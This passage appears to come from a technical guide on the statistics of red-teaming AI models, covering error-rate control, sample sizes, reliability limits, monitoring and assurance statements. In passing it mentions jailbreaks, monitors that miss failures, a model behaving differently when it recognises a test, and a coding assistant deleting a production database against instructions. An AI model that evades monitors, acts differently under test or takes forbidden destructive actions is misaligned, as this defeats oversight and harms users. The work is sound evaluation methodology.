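LOND needs p-values that are independent or positively related. Red-team tests often reuse the same prompts, grader and model, so their results can be related in unknown ways. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) solves this by replacing the p-value with an *e-value*, which, like a stopped e-process, has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The paper's procedure, e-LOND, uses LOND's levels α_t and rejects a hypothesis when its e-value is at least 1/α_t.

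The method keeps the expected false share of discoveries at or below α, however the tests are related. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of rejecting it is at most α_t times its e-value. A rejection makes the list of discoveries at least D + 1 long, so one mistake adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. The expected addition from each test is therefore at most α × γ_t, and these additions sum to no more than α.

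With α = 5%, the 20th test needs an e-value of 8,400 with no earlier discoveries and 1,680 with four. Suppose the hypothesis is that an attack succeeds at most 0.1% of the time, and the team bets on a rate of 5%. Three successes in the first 56 trials are enough to reach 8,400, and three in the first 88 are enough for 1,680. These guarantees don't apply if the team notices a pattern in some data and then tests it on the same data.

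*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) makes e-LOND more powerful by using evidence left over from earlier tests. With the shares above and α = 10%, the first test needs an e-value of 20. If it succeeds, e-LOND requires 30 for the second test, while the improved version requires 10. The improved version also controls the expected value of the highest share of false entries the list ever reaches, which is useful when people can consult the list at any time.

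LORD and a later method, SAFFRON, draw on a limited error allowance as they run tests. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes how SAFFRON regains some of the allowance with each discovery and uses none of it on tests with p-values below a chosen cutoff. SAFFRON can therefore find more failures when real ones are common and easy to detect. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee for both methods from independent tests to some positively related ones, but not to arbitrary dependence.

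When all the tests are available at once, the equivalent method is e-BH, described in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025). For m tests and a target false discovery rate of q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least m/(kq), then flags the tests with the k highest e-values. To flag ten of 200 attacks at a false discovery rate of 10%, each of the ten needs an e-value of at least 200.

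### Comparing two versions

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes far more trials than bounding either version's failure rate. The *power* of a comparison is its probability of detecting a difference of a stated size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts per version is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Kaur calculates that a one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a two-sided test needs 4,670. By the same formula, a one-sided test needs about 37,000 to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, but only about 830 to detect a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Kaur estimates that a set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, has 22.6% power to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%, so a developer using it would miss that improvement more than three times out of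 four.

When failures are rare and two equally safe versions go through the same number of trials, each failure is equally likely to come from either version. The chance that all the failures come from the old version is 6.3% if there are four and 3.1% (1/32) if there are five. So even if the new version never fails, the old one must fail at least five times for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

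Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. McNemar's test uses only the discordant prompts, on which one version fails and the other doesn't, and tests whether one version fails on more of them than chance would explain. If the old version also fails on every prompt where the new one fails, detecting the fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,340 prompts.

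Pairing saves more when failures concentrate on particular prompts, and saves nothing when all prompts are equally likely to produce a failure. Suppose the new version halves every prompt's elicitation probability. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, pairing reduces the requirement only from 3,679 to about 3,430. With a correlation of 0.74, the median that Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured on programming problems, the requirement falls to about 1,870.

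*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare agents with and without a defence on 1,050 attack tasks. The defence blocked 385 attacks that had succeeded without it, and 11 attacks succeeded only with it. The reduction was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. In the other two, only one or two of 70 attacks had succeeded without the defence, so even a perfect defence couldn't have produced a significant result.

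Small paired tests have the same limitation. *SudoBench* (2026) compares conditions on 45 scenarios with a two-sided test. For a significant result, at least six scenarios must change, all in the same direction, so the smallest detectable difference is 13 percentage points. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises this minimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Ten guardrails form 45 pairs, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011. To meet that threshold in an exact test, two guardrails must differ on at least 11 prompts.

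Comparisons between model versions need to account for related prompts, just as single-version tests do. *BioDisclose* (2026) calculates one difference per scenario for each pair of models, rather than one per prompt. It randomly flips the signs of the 24 differences to estimate how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed, and applies Holm's correction across the ten pairs.

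In a study of six models on 1,497 shared exam questions, Mandujano Reyes found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs of models, but only three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline. Under another equally defensible statistical model, its p-value was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Pairing results by question reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth but didn't change the number of significant pairs.

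Often the developer wants to show only that an update has not made the model worse. To do this, the developer has to choose the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate and test whether the true rise is smaller. Finding no significant rise isn't enough, because a small test often misses a real one. If both versions fail 1% of the time, ruling out a rise of half a percentage point with 80% power takes about 4,900 separate prompts per version.

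## How much assurance testing alone can give

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials without a failure, so testing becomes impractical below some rate. Reliability engineers worked out this limit for aircraft and cars long before anyone red-teamed a language model. Language models are much cheaper to test than aircraft, but unlike the weather an aircraft flies through, their inputs may be chosen by someone trying to make them fail.

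### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

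By the zero-failure formula, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers in parallel. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

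### An even chance of another clean run

A failure-free period also predicts surprisingly little about the future. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so it has a chance of e^(−λt) of running for another t hours without a failure. Suppose an observer starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief in each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the rates gives

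chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half.

The result for separate trials is almost the same. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m trials are all clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials, a model has a 50% chance of staying clean for another 10,000 and a 1% chance of staying clean for the next million. The tester can be 95% sure that the model will stay clean for the next 526 trials, but no more.

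The answer depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very low rates, raises the chance from 50% to 71%. But when a prior makes a large difference, most of the confidence comes from the prior rather than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure but can test for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

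### Failure-free miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

without a death. The table extends the calculation to injuries and crashes, for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

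| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, because real cars will have some accidents during the test. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

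Common minor failures are easier to count than rare serious ones, but they are a poor substitute for them. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that measuring safety by disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, encourages developers to reduce disengagements rather than accidents. A red team would have the same problem if it counted mildly unsafe answers to support a claim about weapons.

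### Operational profiles

All these rates depend on the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to match this profile statistically, which engineers in industry had sometimes achieved. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

To build a profile, testers divide the system's use into classes, estimate each class's share and measure its failure rate. The overall failure rate is the sum of each class's share multiplied by its failure rate. Suppose 99.9% of an assistant's requests are ordinary and fail once in a million, while 0.1% are harmful and fail 1% of the time. The overall rate is 11 per million, almost all of it from the harmful requests. If their share rises to 1%, the rate rises to 101 per million. If someone then publishes a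 jailbreak that works on half of the harmful requests, the rate rises to about 5,000 per million.

People use a jailbreak more once it succeeds, so a profile measured before release may be wrong within days. Driving tests differ here because a road doesn't become more common when a car handles it badly. Language models also accept any text, so testers can't list all the classes of input in advance.

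A narrower claim is easier to defend. Salako and Muhammad (2026) limit each claim to an "operational slice" in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. One example is a single software version driving at urban junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. For a language model, a slice might be one model version used in one language with one set of tools.

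### Accelerated testing

Engineers can test a physical part faster by running it hotter or loading it more heavily than normal. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such stress factor, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Attacks are the nearest equivalent for a language model, but a 5% attack success rate doesn't translate into a failure rate in ordinary use. Testers can use importance sampling to convert one rate into the other only if they know how much more likely the test made each failure.

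Testers can also run inputs faster than they arrive in real life. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

test time = R × K × t / P

where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of a mission in hours and P is the allowed chance of failure per mission. With 0.1 seconds per test, their aircraft target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. They doubted that this would help much, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check each answer.

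For language models, the method is more promising when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a month for help with a biological weapon, and the developer wants fewer than one expected failure in ten years. The failure rate must be below 1 in 120,000, and showing this takes about 360,000 trials without a failure. At an assumed cost of one cent per graded trial, that is $3,600. But if any of a million daily queries could cause the failure, the same target takes 11 billion trials and costs $110 million.

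*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the two researchers' earlier argument and notes that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. Assurance is then limited by how far the test setup and the procedure for judging outputs can be trusted. Suppose that, after a clean run, there is still a 1% chance that a fault in the setup is hiding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The expected failure rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, and more trials with the same setup won't reduce it. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, so the evidence may not carry over to real use.

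### Reliability growth

Developers usually fix the failures they find. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to the times between successive failures and uses it to predict the time to the next failure. The tester can then use evidence from earlier versions instead of starting again after each fix.

The gains shrink as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time rose almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

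Butler and Finelli extended such a curve to their aircraft target. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

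Growth models can still be useful for planning. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. The predictions differed at first, but after a correction based on each model's past errors, the best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues would not use such a forecast to support a safety claim, because the latest software change could have greatly increased the failure rate, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

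That objection is stronger for language models. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, whereas further training to block one jailbreak can alter the model's answers to unrelated prompts. A red team can use a growth curve to decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile, but it needs fresh trials to bound the failure rate of the final version.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

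If testing alone can't give enough confidence, assessors must combine it with what they knew beforehand. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify all of these. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

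Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a higher value p. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. These are the two rates that a clean run is worst at telling apart. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of that rate. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, and one with 10% needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between these two figures.

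The next table applies the formula to a language model, with ε at 0.001% and p at 0.1%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% | Clean trials for 95% confidence in at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |

The exact bound takes 2,995 trials, although its 95% has a different meaning.

No number of clean trials can support a claim below ε, because the prior statement gives no reason to believe in any lower rate. If the assessor adds that the rate can't be below one in ten million, a single failure raises the number of trials needed in the first row of the table from 755 to about 10,000. Under the least favourable prior, a good model then almost never fails, so even one failure is strong evidence that the model is bad.

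The hardest part is justifying the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A language model has no such subsystem, though the software around it may. A developer could point to its record with earlier models, but even a good record gives limited support. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula by which ten successes in ten earlier projects give an expected chance of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one succeeds. This assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that all ten really met the target.

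Salako and Muhammad also examined the case where the assessor isn't certain that trials are independent. As the run without failures lengthened, the conservative confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures can be more likely for an unreliable system in persistently easy conditions than for a good system that fails occasionally. In red-teaming, such conditions might arise when an attack generator gets stuck on harmless prompts.

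### Failures that copies and safeguards share

Running more copies of a system produces more evidence, but all the copies have the same design faults. If a jailbreak works on a language model, it will probably work for every customer using that version, so failures may come in bursts after one discovery, even if the average failure rate before it was tiny.

Aircraft engineers tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute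 such results partly to inputs that are hard for every version.

The same problem arises when a second model filters an assistant's answers. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the two failures are independent. If the requests that cause the assistant to fail also tend to produce answers that the filter misses, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Testers should therefore measure the filter on harmful answers the assistant has produced. If the filter stops all of 300 independent answers of this kind, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for them is 1%.

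### Counting failures in real use

A widely used service produces far more trials than any red team. In a mailing-list debate recorded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), the software engineer Derek Jones objected to Kalra and Paddock's fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400, and 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini replied that this can show whether cars already on the road have been safe enough, but regulators have to decide whether to allow them before the cars have driven those miles.

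For language models, deployment data can give a much tighter bound on the failure rate if the developer knows what share of failures its monitoring misses. The correction is the same as for a grader that misses failures. Suppose a service has handled 100 million conversations, with four confirmed failures. To measure detection, staff plant 50 known failures in the logs, and the monitoring finds 20. The 97.5% lower limit on the share detected is 26%, and the 97.5% upper limit on the expected number of detected failures is 10.2. Dividing 10.2 by 26% gives a combined 95% bound of 39 failures in 100 million conversations, or 0.39 per million. Before release, 10,000 trials without a failure would have given a bound of 300 per million.

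This calculation assumes that conversations are independent and that real failures are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the true detection rate could be as low as 1%, the bound rises to 10 per million, and if it could be zero, there is no bound. Detection may be worst for the most serious harms, because a criminal who receives working instructions has no reason to report them and the damage may take months to appear. The bound also applies only to the model version and traffic that produced the data.

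Assurance also depends on how much detail the failure log records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knew which type of failure it was needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knew only that the monitor had failed. With a weaker prior, no number of further correct decisions was enough. Because less detail led to a more optimistic result, they propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and reporting the lowest confidence. A language model's incident log should likewise separate types of failure, such as leaking personal data and helping with weapons.

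Public incident reports can show that a failure is possible, but they usually omit the total number of uses, which is needed to estimate the failure's rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends structured incident data and cites aviation's anonymous reporting system as a model. To support a bound on the failure rate, such a system would also need usage figures and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

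A staged release lets a developer collect this evidence with less exposure. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage supports a larger next stage. With a uniform prior, a model that has passed 10,000 trials has a 91% chance of handling the next 1,000 uses without a failure, but only a 10% chance of reaching 100,000 failure-free runs in total, including the trials. Releasing it in stages doesn't change that 10% chance, but the developer can stop after the first failure instead of discovering many at once.

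### Can better methods move the limit?

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no method could validate ultra-high dependability in complex software before it had been in use for a long time. They argued that combining a clean test with a good development record helps, but not dramatically. Formal proofs apply to a description of the system and its environment, which may not match reality. They therefore suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so safety also had to rely on separate mechanisms.

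Kaur similarly argues that rare catastrophic harms need evidence other than benchmarks, but also shows how better elicitation could raise the limit on what testing can show. One clean run of a hypothetical campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Rare-event methods such as importance sampling could also raise the limit. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini themselves rejected a fixed numerical limit for all systems, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the technology.

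The case for better elicitation is strongest when testers have examples of the failure, because they can build positive controls and check whether a rare-event method covers the known ways of failing. For a catastrophic harm that no model has yet caused, testers have to build artificial examples and assume that a real failure would be as easy to find. Kaur says it is an open question how well adaptive elicitation works on rare harms.

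Limits outside the model avoid part of this problem. If a bank caps an agent's transfers at $100 a day, the agent can't lose more than that through the account, however often it misbehaves. The developer still has to show that the cap works and that the agent can't reach another account, but those claims are narrower than a claim about everything the model might do. No similar cap exists for dangerous information once a user has read it, so claims about that harm depend much more on the model and its filters.

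## Writing and checking the assurance statement

An assurance statement is the sentence or short paragraph in which a red team reports what its results support. A reader should be able to recompute the bound from it and see which assumptions the bound depends on.

Suppose a red team has tested an assistant in six harm categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, self-harm, harassment and fraud. It sent 3,000 independent prompts in each category and collected one response to each. People reviewed every response the grader flagged and confirmed one failure in fraud and none in the other five categories.

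### The fields a reader needs

The table shows what the team has to publish, either in the statement or beside it.

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Harm definition | Text that a person could use to commit the harm, with written criteria for each category |
| Population | Single English requests from attack generator G |
| Configuration | Model version, production system prompt and filters, temperature 1, no tools |
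| Trial unit | One prompt with one response |
| Counts | 3,000 trials per category; one confirmed failure in fraud, none elsewhere |
| Responses per prompt | One |
| Links between trials | None: each prompt is a separate draw from the generator |
| Grader error | People reviewed all flags; sensitivity taken as 90% in every category |
| Stopping rule | 3,000 trials per category, chosen in advance, with one analysis |
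| Number of tests | Six categories, all reported; no earlier or discarded runs |
| Bound and confidence level | 0.18% for five categories and 0.26% for fraud, at 95% for all six together |

Many of these fields come from a 22-field template that Kaur proposes for red-team runs without failures, with one copy for each harm category and model. The template has no field for the grader's error rate, the stopping rule, the number of tests or the system's configuration. Each of these can change the bound or what it applies to. The missing grader field is surprising because Kaur treats a harm rate as depending partly on the scoring rule.

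Kaur also asks for information that the table leaves out, including how often the procedure elicits harm from unsafe and from acceptable models (q₁ and q₀), and how well results hold up on reworded prompts and new families of attack. Kaur's claim that developers already hold the data for every field is too optimistic, because measuring q₁ requires a positive control and, as Kaur concedes, q₀ is even harder to estimate. A team that can only put an upper limit on q₀ can use that limit instead, since this understates the evidence from a clean run rather than exaggerating it.

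### Nine public disclosures

Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025. Only one reported outcome included the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents described how closely related the trials were. Kaur doesn't identify the outcome, but it is probably the Claude 2 result of four flagged prompts out of 328, which still omits the number of harmful responses.

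A percentage can't replace the counts of failures and trials. A harm rate of "0.0%" could mean no failures in 100 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3%. It could also mean four failures in 10,000 trials, because 0.04% rounds to 0.0%. That gives an upper bound of 0.09%, about 30 times lower, even though the model failed.

The review is small, and Kaur doesn't explain how the documents were chosen or coded, leaving the full audit for a separate paper. The newest document in the review is 18 months old, and some practice has improved since then. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives confidence intervals for some of its results.

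### Official guidance on uncertainty

According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding overgeneralised claims. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

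A comment by researchers at Princeton University gives more detail. The draft names two sources of variation: the model's random sampling, and the choice of test items from all those the testers might have used. It warns that other factors, such as prompt format, can shift the results even though the statistical analysis doesn't include them. In the six-category example, every response came from a new prompt, so the bound covers both sources. It doesn't cover the effect of a different system prompt.

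The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or which changes to a system should trigger a new one.

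NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models, adds that evaluators should disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. In the example, they would state the assumptions that the prompts are independent and that the grader is equally sensitive in every category. A newer NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027, but it concerns how much AI adds to what people can do.

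*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, covers automated evaluations but excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. It also asks testers to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, but that sample will contain few real failures if the model rarely fails.

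The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what it claims to, the result must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to repeat it. These terms alone don't specify how many trials are enough or which confidence level to use. Fifty clean trials could be valid and reproducible and still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

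### From counts to a sentence

The red team wants 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once, so it gives each category a sixth of the 5% error allowance, or 0.83%. It then divides each bound by the grader's sensitivity.

| Step | No failures in 3,000 | One failure in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% bound for a single category | 0.100% | 0.158% |
| Same, with an error allowance of 0.83% | 0.159% | 0.228% |
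| Divided by a sensitivity of 0.9 | 0.177% | 0.253% |

The bounds are about 0.18% and 0.25%. In the published sentence, the team should round 0.253% up to 0.26%, because rounding down would claim slightly more than the test supports. It can then write:

> With 95% confidence across all six categories, the listed version and configuration of the assistant gives a harmful answer to less than 0.18% of single requests from generator G in each of five categories (biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, self-harm and harassment), and to less than 0.26% for fraud. This assumes that the grader catches 90% of failures in every category.

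The Box Commons points out that insurers and other non-specialists also use evaluation results. For them, the team could add that 0.18% is 18 harmful answers per 10,000 requests of this kind.

The grader's 90% sensitivity is the weakest number in the sentence. If it came from a test in which the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures, its lower limit is 78%. Splitting the error allowance equally between the sensitivity and the failure counts then raises the bounds to about 0.23% and 0.33%. Sensitivity may also differ between categories. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of real failures in biology, and a miss rate that high would raise the bound for biological weapons from 0.18% to 0.24%.

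If the team had planned to publish only one limit, for the worst category, it would not have had to divide the allowance. That limit would have been 0.18% (0.158% divided by 0.9) for all six categories. But with 20 failures in fraud, it would have been 1.1% for all six. Choosing between the two methods after seeing the results could invalidate the 95% guarantee.

Kaur's "claims ladder" lists how many clean prompts, meaning prompts with no recorded failures, each kind of claim requires. It takes 1,386 clean prompts to double the odds in favour of a 0.05% failure rate over a 0.1% rate, and 4,602 to multiply them by ten. A category with 3,000 clean prompts falls between the two. A model with a 0.1% failure rate also appears to have less than a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-prompt test, but only if the grader is perfect. If the grader detects 90% of failures, that chance rises to 6.7%.

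### Three tempting sentences

"The assistant produced no harmful outputs" is false because of the fraud case. For the other five categories, it is true only if the grader missed nothing. It would be accurate to say that reviewers confirmed no failures in the 15,000 responses in those categories. Kaur would still want the bound stated beside it.

The claim "The assistant is 99.9% safe" probably comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 3,000 is 0.1%. That calculation covers one category and assumes a perfect grader. To support 99.9% in all six categories with this grader, the team would need about 5,300 clean prompts in each. The word "safe" also includes harms nobody tested. Some readers will take the figure as the probability that the assistant is safe, which can't be calculated from test results without a prior.

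If the team pooled the six categories, it could report an even higher figure, "99.97%", because one failure in 18,000 trials bounds the failure rate at 0.03% after the grader correction. That bound is valid for an equal mix of the categories, but it would also allow a failure rate of 0.18% in one category if the other five never failed.

"Robust to attack" is the least supported of the three, because no one in this test adapted a prompt after seeing a refusal. Even if the average failure rate is only 0.18% per attempt, an attacker who just resends the same requests could get a failure on up to 16% of them within 100 independent attempts each. Supporting a claim about adaptive attackers would require counting each whole campaign as one trial. If 59 campaigns produced no successes, as judged by a perfect grader, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds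 would be 5%.

### Judging someone else's claim

A reader can often find the fault in a published claim with a little arithmetic. The later questions below take longer, because the answers may appear only in the tester's records.

1. How many trials and how many failures were there? Without both counts, nobody can check the bound.
2. Is the claimed limit below 3 divided by the number of trials? If so, the test can't support it at 95% confidence, even with no failures. "Less than one in 10,000" after 5,000 trials fails here.
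3. Does the claim cover more than the test did? Words such as "users", "attackers" and "safe" often extend a result from one set of prompts to people and harms outside it.
4. What counted as a trial? If 10,000 responses came from 100 prompts, repeat the second question with 100. If the prompts came from ten templates, try ten.
5. Did the team test the system that people will use? A different model version, filter, tool or temperature can change the failure rate.
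6. What share of known failures did the grader catch? If it caught half, the bound doubles. If nobody measured this, the bound applies only to failures that the grader can recognise.
7. Has the same procedure found this kind of failure in a model known to have it? If not, a clean run may only show that the attacks were weak.
8. When did the team decide how many trials to run, and what else did it test? Ask for a plan dated before the first trial and a list of every run, category and version. A lucky pass on the fourteenth run looks the same in a report as a pass on the first.
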